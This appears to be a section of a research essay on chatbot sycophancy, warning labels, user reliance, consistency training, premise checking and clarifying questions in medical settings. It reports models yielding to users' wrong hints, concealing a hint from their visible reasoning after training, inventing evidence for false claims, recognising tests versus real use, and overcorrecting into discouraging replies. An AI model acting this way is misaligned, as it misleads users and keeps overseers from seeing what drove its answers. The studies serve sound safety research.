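People stop noticing a warning that keeps appearing without consequences, an effect psychologists call habituation. If a chatbot gives bad advice in 5 of 100 answers and attaches the same warning to all of them, a user who checks every answer will find nothing wrong with 95 of them. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, expect static disclaimers to lose their effect for this reason, and suggest varying them or showing them only when errors are especially likely. The experiments on warnings in this section each tested people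 in a short session, so they probably miss most of this decline.

Advice to consult a medical professional has become routine in models' answers to medical questions. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% gave this advice, in some cases only if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The researchers had classed 77 of the questions as suitable for self-care or a later check. Only 27 of the 908 answers lacked the advice, so at least 281 of the 308 answers to those 77 questions (91%) included it.

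The 97% figure counts disclaimers and referrals together, so it doesn't show how often the models mentioned their own limits. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent cases. But the man sees only his own answer, so he can't tell whether the chatbot says "see a doctor" because of his chest symptoms or says it to nearly everyone.

### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Two experiments tested the wording of ChatGPT's own warning. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the diagnosis they had not chosen was correct. They changed their answer 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

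The result is weaker than the title suggests. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true rate with the warning could be from about 8% to 32%. The students also ignored most of the advice to begin with, which left little reliance for a warning to reduce. And because the researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, changing one's mind was neither right nor wrong.

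In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had American adults read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, written with ChatGPT. In the first experiment, with 603 people, adding a disclaimer after the article had no significant effect on trust in AI or on how far the article swayed people's views. A longer passage before the article, explaining why AI text can be biased or invented, lowered trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

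In the subtitle of *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar makes the bolder claim that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence". In the study, 52 people, most of them highly educated, rated short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine or AI. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. Across 378 sets of ratings, the position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people thought it had influenced them.

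On that 1-to-5 measure, participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when there was a bold one, so the ratings must largely reflect something else. Todkar also interprets the banner's score of 3.11 on the AI paragraphs as a sign of "banner blindness", but that is only 0.01 below the score with no disclaimer.

To show overconfidence, Todkar would have needed to compare people's trust with and without a disclaimer, and to check whether they trusted paragraphs that were wrong. The published results include neither. The support for the subtitle comes from written comments, such as one from a participant who felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Some people evidently react this way, but the published results don't show how many.

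### Trusting the chatbot less but still taking its side

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin's *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that companies and public bodies offer to customers, patients or staff. They separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism, so researchers have mostly had to guess at which step a warning failed. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They add that companies often advertise the same product as reliable, which invites users to disbelieve the warning.

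The largest test of a warning about sycophancy shows that people can become more sceptical of a chatbot without relying on it less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. A control group saw no banner, while everyone else saw one above the chat throughout. One version stated only that the chatbot was AI. Another warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third added that this can harm relationships.

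The AI label alone had no measurable effect. Both sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). But people who saw the warnings were about as convinced that they had been in the right as people who didn't, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. A small benefit is still possible, since the 95% intervals for feeling in the right extend to a fall of about 0.20 standard deviations. Even if the fall were that large, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would feel less in the right than a randomly chosen person who didn't only about 56% of the time.

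Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling understood may be what sways people, and the warnings did not reduce that feeling. People may also accept that chatbots flatter other users but doubt that it is happening to them.

### Rejecting right answers too

Everyone in that experiment talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so it can't show how the warning would affect people's reliance on good advice. Overreliance means acting on a model's answer when it is wrong. As with training, reducing overreliance is an improvement only if people still accept right answers, so a test has to measure reliance on both right and wrong answers.

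Bo and colleagues tested whether warnings change how far people rely on a model's answers. They gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from the law school admission test. Each person answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was right half the time. One group saw it with a disclaimer that the model might lack context and that they should verify the information. A second group saw highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A third read an argument that only implied the answer. The researchers counted only cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

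The last two columns below, calculated from their results, show the share of good decisions if the advice in such disagreements is right 50% or 90% of the time.

| Logic questions | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Good decisions, advice 50% right | Good decisions, advice 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
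| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting helped people reject wrong advice, but also seems to have put them off right advice (that fall could be chance). If the figures are accurate, it would improve decisions slightly with an unreliable model and make them much worse with a good one. In general, suppose that a share p of the advice is right, and a warning cuts acceptance of wrong advice by b and of right advice by a. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the warning helps only when

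(1 − p) × b > p × a

Highlighting improves results by 18 points when the advice is wrong and worsens them by 14 points when it is right, so it helps only if less than about 56% of the advice is right. As models improve, a warning that reduces trust equally in right and wrong advice does more and more harm.

The two errors are rarely equally harmful. If the chatbot tells the man that he is probably fine, he could die from wrongly believing it, whereas wrongly doubting it would only lead to an unnecessary appointment. A warning might then be worthwhile even if it caused more mistakes than it prevented. But if the chatbot tells him to see a doctor today, the same distrust could keep him at home.

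The disclaimer is the only intervention in the table that improved both columns, which makes it the best evidence for general warnings, but that evidence is weak. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons between people's reliance on right advice and their reliance on wrong advice, across the logic questions and a task in which people guessed the number of beans in a jar. Only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and one such result in 12 could easily be luck. On the bean task, no intervention clearly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task.

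### When the answer itself sounds unsure

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer, and the wording can greatly change how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied whether people would use a model's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap is far too wide to be chance.

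Such a strong signal is useful only if the model expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and people react to its phrasing as they did in that experiment.

| How the model phrases its answers (invented) | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | Right answers accepted, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain every time | 19 | 77 |
| Unsure about 15 wrong and 5 right answers | 5 | 72 |
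| Unsure about 4 wrong and 16 right answers | 16 | 62 |

In the middle row, people avoid 14 wrong answers but also lose 5 right ones. In the bottom row, where the doubt is no better than random, they avoid 3 or 4 wrong answers and lose about 15 right ones.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that users can't make up for misplaced confidence signals. They showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, including a starting dose five times too high. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, high confidence made an answer seem more accurate by about a sixth of a standard deviation, roughly the same difference as the answer being correct. The study detected no difference in the signal's effect between right and wrong answers,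 so a false signal misled people about as much as a true one helped them.

These effects are much smaller than those for the trivia phrases, perhaps because people were rating a full answer instead of choosing whether to look something up. Many people were also unsure what the signal meant. In interviews with eight users, some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or matched the source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so they didn't need to.

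Better calibration, which means matching stated confidence to actual accuracy, seems to help. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and others (2025) in which it made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But it may not help the man with the tight chest, because the model's confidence applies to the question he typed, which didn't mention the stairs.

### Warnings about a particular error or weakness

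In their second experiment, with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues followed the misleading article with a short note saying that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and giving the main criticisms of the theory. The note reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations, which means that a person who read it would be less swayed than one who didn't in about 60% of random pairs. Also giving people the general explanation of AI's faults before the article reduced its influence further, to an undetectable level.

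The note worked because someone had already found the errors. A company that knows a particular answer is wrong should correct it instead of adding a warning, so this result is most useful to third parties such as fact-checkers.

Showing people where to look is more practical. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested colour-coded highlighting of doubtful information with people researching products. According to Bo and colleagues, it reduced overreliance. A shopper can look up a highlighted figure, but a reader has little to check when a word in a logical argument is highlighted. Citing sources may also help by giving people something to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and others (2025) in which people relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited, while explanations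 alone made them accept more answers, both right and wrong.

The most promising approach is to describe where a system tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people such descriptions for particular groups of cases. In three experiments, the descriptions could significantly improve the combined accuracy of person and machine. They redirected trust instead of just lowering it, as people relied more on the system in cases that had no description, presumably because they inferred that it was dependable there.

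For the man, an equivalent might be a notice that the chatbot often underestimates chest symptoms when people don't mention whether effort brings them on. The notice would warn him and tell him which fact to add. However, the company would have to find the pattern first, and Cabrera and colleagues worked with defined groups of cases in a dataset, which are easier to describe than everything people ask a chatbot.

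### Users who cannot see the errors

Even without warnings, users might eventually learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

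Participants bid less when the tool was less reliable, but only slightly. A chance at $0.50 is worth $0.45 if the tool succeeds 90% of the time and $0.25 if it succeeds 50% of the time. The value fell by $0.20, but bids fell by only $0.06. This may be partly because participants had to write their own prompts and doubted their ability even with a good tool.

These errors were also easy to see because the intended diagram was there for comparison, whereas the man has nothing to compare his answer with. Someone who notices only one error in five would think a tool that fails half the time fails only 10% of the time, and these figures suggest they would bid on that basis.

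Misleading prompts make this worse, since the wrong answer is often the one the user expected. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happens. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people manipulative and neutral replies side by side. Participants often missed flattery and politeness or took them for ordinary helpfulness. A chatbot that agrees with its users can therefore keep seeming reliable even if it is often wrong.

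A user who ignores a general disclaimer is behaving much as most people in these experiments did, so by the substitution test, ignoring it is weak evidence of carelessness, whatever weight a court gives the disclaimer. We could fairly expect more of the man if the answer had begun, "This assumes the tightness does not come on with effort. If it does, see a doctor today." None of these experiments tested a warning that specific, and to write it, the chatbot would have to detect that the prompt left out whether the tightness came on with effort.

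## What developers can build into the model, and what it costs

The developer can try to change the model's training so that it notices when a message leaves out an important fact. Neither the man with the tight chest nor a writer of disclaimers can give it that ability.

### One update for every user

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT more flattering for everyone who received it, including those skilled at prompting. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. It promised to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and the system prompt, and to have more users test new versions before release.

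A developer can also make a model more sycophantic while pursuing a reasonable aim. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. Frightened patients may well prefer a warm chatbot, but they are also the people a wrong answer could hurt most.

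Developers can try to fix this in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, but they can't count on simply deleting its preference for agreeing with users. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models switched away from a correct choice in 22–55% of cases. The researchers then tried to remove the part of each model's internal activity that tracked agreement with the user. In one reward model, this cut the rate on MMLU from 50% to 36% but raised it on maths problems from 76% to 89%.

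### Training a model to ignore the hint

Most of the work on leading prompts uses consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a hint. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the standard version, which has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
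2. Add a hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is B". The hint points to a random option, so it is sometimes right.
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the question with the hint.

In effect, this turns an investigator's neutral rerun into a training exercise. It is cheap because nobody needs to know the correct answer.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, as

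L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(y | x)

Here y is the recorded answer, x is a version of the question with a hint, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. θ represents the model's adjustable settings, and the sum runs over all the hinted questions. If the model gives the recorded answer with probability 0.5, that question adds −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only about 0.11. Because y stays fixed, the model reduces the loss by answering as if the hint were not there.

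Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt pointed to it. For the kind of hint used in training, this excess fell from 23 percentage points to 3. Across eight other kinds of bias, it fell from an average of 43 to 27. A control model trained on its own answers to neutral prompts averaged 38 on the same eight, so about 5 of those 16 points came from the additional training rather than the hints.

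The training helped more with some prompts than others. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the rate at which the model dropped a correct answer fell from 50% to 17%. When the prompt contained an argument for a wrong option, the excess fell only from 67 to 59 points. The training also didn't make answers more stable when the researchers reworded a question without adding a hint. A developer that trains a model to resist hints like "I think it's B" therefore can't assume the model will also handle the small wording changes that Parikh tested.

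Most side effects were small. Accuracy on neutral questions went from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as for the control model. But on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, a drop that someone who needs a quotation copied with its misspellings intact would notice.

### Results on newer models

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to several Google models. They counted how often each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, and tested its general knowledge on MMLU questions that contained no suggested answer.

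| | Avoided the wrong suggestion | Correct without a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, after consistency training | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, after consistency training | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, after training on an older model's answers | 81.4% | 66.4% |

Gemma improved on both measures. For Gemini, which was already fairly resistant, the bargain is less clear. The training prevented about 3.2 failures per 100 questions with a wrong suggestion and added 1.2 errors per 100 questions without one. If p is the share of questions that contain a wrong suggestion and both kinds of error are equally bad, the training helps only when

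3.2 × p > 1.2 × (1 − p)

which means that p must exceed about 27%. The added errors may partly be chance, but a model that already resists most hints has less to gain from further training and just as much to lose.

The last row shows the result of reusing old training data to save effort. The recorded answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, and training on them made Gemini worse on both measures. A developer therefore has to generate new answers each time it applies consistency training to a new model.

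A later variant, described in Han, Fujimoto and colleagues' *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), seems to do better. The model being trained writes its own answer to the question with the hint, and a frozen copy that sees the neutral question rates each word by how likely it would have been to write it. Across three families of models, this reduced how often models adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the standard method reduced it to 11.2%. In these experiments, the standard method also lowered one model's score on a maths benchmark by 28 points, far more than Chua or Irpan reported, while the new method largely avoided such losses.

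### Following the hint without mentioning it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the hint sometimes appears in that reasoning. Imran and colleagues found that standard consistency training made the hint appear less often in two models' reasoning, even when their answers still followed it. This is a serious side effect because it makes failures harder to trace: the visible reasoning is less likely to show what influenced the answer.

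Their alternative scores only the final choice and leaves the model free to write whatever reasoning it likes. For each question, the developer samples many answers with and without the hint. An answer to the hinted question earns

reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

where p is the share of answers that follow the hint, p₀ is the share that choose the same option when there is no hint, and T is 1 if this particular answer follows the hint and 0 if it does not. Suppose the model picks the hinted option 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it. An answer that follows the hint earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that resists it earns −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. The rewards shrink as the two rates approach each other.

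This method reduced hint-following at least as much as the standard one on kinds of bias that were not in the training, and the models still mentioned the hint about as often as before, or more often. One of the two models did mention the hint less when it was the kind used in training. The method needed less data than the standard version, 64 questions instead of 2,048 examples, but it used more computing power because the researchers sampled 128 answers to each of the two forms of every question, or 16,384 in all.

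### Losing the correct hints as well

Users are often right, and a model should benefit when they are. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four consistency training methods on two small open models and found that all four weakened correct hints about as much as wrong ones. When they pooled hints from every position in the prompt, correct hints lost 10–36% more influence than wrong ones. That range excludes one model that training had barely made more resistant to wrong hints.

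This happens because the loss formula uses an answer recorded from a prompt without the hint, which makes ignoring the hint the best strategy whether or not the hint is right. When Gupta and colleagues changed the recorded answers to reflect whether the hint was correct, they mostly weakened the whole effect.

In a multiple-choice test, "I think it's B" contains no evidence, so a model can reasonably ignore it. But real users often have grounds for what they believe. A woman who writes "I think it's my gallstones again" may recognise the pain from two earlier attacks, and a model that has learned to discount her opinion could discount the best clue in the message. Most tests use only wrong hints, so they can't detect this problem.

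The position of the hint matters too. Gupta and colleagues put every training hint before the question. On a separate set of test questions, all four methods removed at least 80% of the harmful hint-following when the hint came first, but two of the methods removed only 14–28% when the hint came after the answer options. The man with the tight chest put his hint, "Could this be stress?", at the end of his message. Developers can vary the position in training, as Chua and colleagues did, but they need to test each position separately.

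Consistency training also assumes that the model's neutral answers are good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately made models sycophantic and then applied seven forms of consistency training, including the standard one. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12–42% of runs. Developers should therefore measure sycophancy again after consistency training. Because these models were made sycophantic on purpose, the results don't show that the training would usually make a commercial model worse.

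### Giving way because the model is unsure

Some of what looks like sycophancy may come from gaps in the model's knowledge. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, first measured how unsure seven models were by asking each question 50 or 100 times and calculating the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of runs that gave answer a. If every run gives the same answer, H is 0. If the runs split evenly between two answers, H is 1. The researchers then let the model answer once more, suggested a new, incorrect option and counted how often the model switched to it.

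| Switched to the new wrong option, average of seven models | Every run had agreed (H = 0) | Runs had differed (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

This fits the account by Shapira and colleagues, in which training for human approval changes a model's answers most where it was undecided. The remedy depends on the kind of switching. A model that drops an answer it was confident in should be trained to keep it. Training a model to keep its guesses would only make it repeat them when challenged, so it would do better to say it is uncertain or look the matter up.

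In medicine, though, uncertainty explains only a small part of the problem. GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model tested, switched answers on 16.6% of the diagnosis questions it had answered consistently and on 18.1% of those it had not. Consistency across runs also doesn't prove that a model knows the answer, because it can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Correcting false premises

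A model can handle a false premise by listing the assumptions in a question, checking each one against what it has learned or can look up, and correcting any that fail before it answers. If the man asks what else makes a chest feel tight "since heart trouble never starts before 60", the model should tell him that the claim about age is false and then discuss what might be causing the tightness.

Models rarely sound less confident when they miss a false assumption in a question. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rested on something false. Using five models' confidence in their answers to identify these questions worked little better than chance. A developer therefore can't rely on the model to sound hesitant and needs a separate check on the premise.

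Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that such checks tend to reject true assumptions as well. The scores below are for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model they tested.

| Assumptions judged correctly | False ones | True ones |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about cancer, no documents | 93.0% | 32.8% |
| Questions about cancer, with web search | 96.0% | 31.0% |
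| Questions built from a database of facts, no documents | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Questions built from a database of facts, with web search | 93.7% | 76.3% |

Letting the model reason at length before it judged did not help, and on the cancer questions it made the model reject even more true assumptions.

How much this matters depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues classified 100 real chatbot prompts and found false premises in about 13% of them, though the sample was small and the true share could be from about 8% to 21%. Suppose 1,000 questions each contain one assumption, 130 of the assumptions are false, and the checker performs as in the last row of the table. It would catch 122 of the false assumptions and wrongly reject 206 of the true ones, so nearly two-thirds of its corrections would be mistaken.

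Wang and colleagues weighted their results in this way and concluded that simply answering the question gave the best results overall, although plain answers seldom challenged a false premise. Their score treats missing a false premise and disputing a true one as equally bad. If plain answering caught none of the 130, the checker in this example would be worth having once the first error was more than about 1.7 times as harmful as the second. Missing a mistaken belief about heart attacks easily exceeds that threshold, though missing one about the plot of a film probably doesn't. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people asking about medicine or law may also hold false beliefs more often than chatbot users in general.

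Step-by-step reasoning helps somewhat. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model Sathyanathan and colleagues tested, responded correctly to 68.6% of false claims without reasoning and 73.7% with it, and lost only one percentage point on true claims. A smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, gained 12.5 points on false claims and lost 7.0 on true ones. Reasoning also made models more decisive when the evidence was mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a balanced answer to 18.5% of such claims without reasoning and only 5.0% with it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones seem to do better.

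### Asking instead of guessing

Neither method would have helped the man much, because his message was true but left out the stairs. A model trained to ignore "Could this be stress?" would still not have that information. When a user leaves something out, the developer can only train the model to ask for more detail.

Asking is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the nuisance. Let g be the chance that an immediate answer is right, r the chance that an answer after one question is right, L the harm of a wrong answer and c the cost of asking, in the same units as L. The model should ask when

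(r − g) × L > c

Suppose one question would raise the chance of a right answer from 90% to 97%, and the bother of answering it counts as 1 unit of harm. If a wrong answer would do 200 units of harm, as it easily could for chest pain, the benefit of asking is 0.07 × 200 = 14, so the model should ask. If a wrong answer would do no more harm than the question, as when choosing a cat's name, the benefit is at most 0.07, so the model should just answer. By the same formula, a vague question is useless because it bothers the user as much as a good one and leaves r close to g.

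Both parts of this are hard for current models. According to its subtitle, *Knowing but Not Showing* found that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Instructions alone don't solve the problem. In experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models told to ask for clarification either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact.

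Li and colleagues therefore propose training with two rewards. One depends on whether the model asks when a question is ambiguous and answers when it is clear. The other measures how much the user's reply helps:

information gain = log P(right answer | with the reply) − log P(right answer | without it)

If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A question such as "Can you tell me more?" that leaves the probability at 0.2 has a gain of zero. This rewards a model for asking the man about effort but not for asking how he feels about his job.

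Developers can also use a model's internal activity to detect when a question lacks information. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to do this and tested them on 423 conversations with a simulated user who answered clarifying questions. When a probe decided whether the model should answer yet, the share of tasks completed came within 0.08 of the share achieved when the model was told exactly which turns lacked information.

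That is encouraging, but the probes trained on single questions failed to detect when a conversation had supplied enough information. Probes trained on conversations could detect it, but no better than a simple program that looked only at which words appeared. The internal signal may therefore add little in a real dialogue, where the missing fact can arrive in any message.

Tests of this ability have to penalise needless questions, or a model that always asks will score best. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a benchmark, HiL-Bench, that deducts points both for asking too much and for failing to ask. Another benchmark, LHAW, removes information from tasks to create 285 underspecified versions, and models differ widely in how they fill the gaps.

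For urgent matters, a model can answer and ask a question in the same reply. It can tell the man that stress is a possible cause but that tightness brought on by effort needs a doctor today, then ask which applies to him. That way, he has the crucial advice even if he doesn't reply.

### What developers promise and how recent models score

The leading companies have published how they want their models to behave. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that its models should not flatter users or agree with them all the time, and that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on the user's phrasing. It also wants models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a clarifying question. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude should not be sycophantic and should be tactful without becoming dishonest.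 Neither document states how often the models meet these aims, but outsiders can test this by varying a question's wording and comparing the answers.

Recent models still often fail under misleading prompts. In its system card (testing report) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the caregiver experiment by Mishra and colleagues, Sonnet 5 went wrong in most cases when the caregiver wanted the worse treatment, and GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in about a third. These results are compatible, because a model can be much better than its predecessor and still give way under repeated pressure.

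Developers' own scores may also look better than everyday performance. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, although the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. Outside researchers should therefore repeat the developers' tests with prompts the developers have not seen.

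### Contrary models, advocacy and fiction

A developer can also overcorrect. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies (too discouraging, dismissive or moralising) than its predecessor. Many newer models in Parikh's experiment agreed less after an obvious leading question than after a neutral one. The user's opinion still influences such a model, but in the opposite direction, which is just as bad for a user who is right. A developer that measures only how often its model agrees with mistaken users would count this as progress.

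Sometimes the user wants a one-sided text. A tenant who asks for the strongest case against a landlord should get it, and a novelist writing a quack doctor who insists that heart trouble never starts before 60 doesn't want the character corrected. Anthropic's constitution allows for this by applying its honesty rules to Claude's sincere assertions, not to persuasive writing or role-play that the user has set up.

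The difficult requests are for factual writing that supports a false claim. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 answers in which two models had supported false claims. In 43% of them, the reasoning showed signs of deception, such as leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. About 12% involved invented evidence, almost always after the user had asked for an article or report. Leaving out the other side's evidence is normal in a debate speech, but inventing a study is wrong in any text presented as factual. Developers can train a model not to invent evidence without making it refuse to argue a case.

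Since the model can't determine how the tenant will use the letter, it could add a sentence at the end to point out that the letter leaves out the landlord's best arguments. A tenant who only wanted a letter can delete that sentence in a second.

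## What the deploying organisation can change

A developer trains one model for users as different as tenants, novelists and people with chest pain. A deployer usually serves a narrower group, so it can make choices that would be wrong for most other users.

A clinic that treats kidney disease caused by diabetes might run a chatbot on its website. A patient types, "Should I still take my metformin?" Most people prescribed this common diabetes drug should keep taking it, but this patient has been vomiting since last night and doesn't mention it. Damaged kidneys clear metformin poorly when a patient is dehydrated, so doctors usually tell patients like her to pause it and ring the clinic. If the chatbot replies "Keep taking it as prescribed", the answer fits her question, but following it could put her in hospital.

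### What the clinic knows about its patients

The developer has only a six-word question from a stranger. The clinic knows that everyone who uses its chatbot has kidney disease, and it has their latest blood tests. Its nurses know from years of phone calls that patients often ask about their tablets because they feel ill, and its doctors know how much harm a wrong answer can do.

This knowledge affects whether the chatbot should ask a question before answering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong answer is 40 times as bad as the bother of being asked one question, and that the question would identify every patient who is vomiting. If 2% of the people who ask a general chatbot about metformin are vomiting, the benefit of asking is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, which is less than the bother, counted as 1, so the chatbot should answer without asking. If 15% of those who ask the clinic's chatbot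 are vomiting, the benefit is 0.15 × 40 = 6, so it should ask.

In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how general chatbots answer questions about this disease. In June and July 2026 they put 42 questions once each to six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, through the public websites. Five clinicians, who did not know which chatbot wrote each answer, rated all 252 answers. At least three of the five judged 30 answers (11.9%) potentially unsafe. ChatGPT gave 3 of these and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, gave 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

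Most of the unsafe answers sounded sensible. Doubao recommended daily fluid limits, some as low as 600–800 ml, without establishing how much urine the patient passed or whether they had heart failure. DeepSeek called an early fall in kidney function after starting protective drugs a "good sign", which could lead a patient to ignore a real decline.

The last column of this table is a judgement about which control would help most, since Yu and colleagues did not test any.

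| Problem in the unsafe answers | Answers | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete account of a drug's uses, monitoring or side effects | 9 | Instructions on what every answer about a drug must include |
| Fluid advice not fitted to the patient | 6 | Questions before the answer |
| Rigid numbers or diet rules | 4 | Questions before the answer |
| False reassurance or misread test results | 4 | Hand-over to a clinician |
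| Unsupported claims about causes or outlook | 4 | Approved sources |
| Wrong criteria for diagnosis or referral | 3 | Approved sources |

The researchers kept only the first reply to each question and never answered a chatbot's follow-up questions. The 11.9% figure may therefore overstate the danger for patients who continue the conversation.

### Whether to use a chatbot at all

The clinic could limit its chatbot to appointments and directions, and have it answer any message about medicines with the nurses' phone number. This protects the patient if a nurse picks up, but if the line is closed until Monday, she may turn to a general chatbot that has no information about her kidneys.

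The deployer can also have a doctor write fixed answers to some questions. If every question about metformin brings up a page that begins, "If you are vomiting or can't keep fluids down, stop taking it and ring us," the patient gets the right advice without having to mention that she is ill. Fixed answers work well for a few common and dangerous questions, but nobody can write one for every combination of drugs and symptoms.

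### Asking for the missing facts

Yu and colleagues propose that the chatbot should ask for the relevant clinical facts when a message is about medicines, test results, fluids, diet or referrals. If the patient doesn't supply them, the chatbot should answer cautiously and say what it is unsure of.

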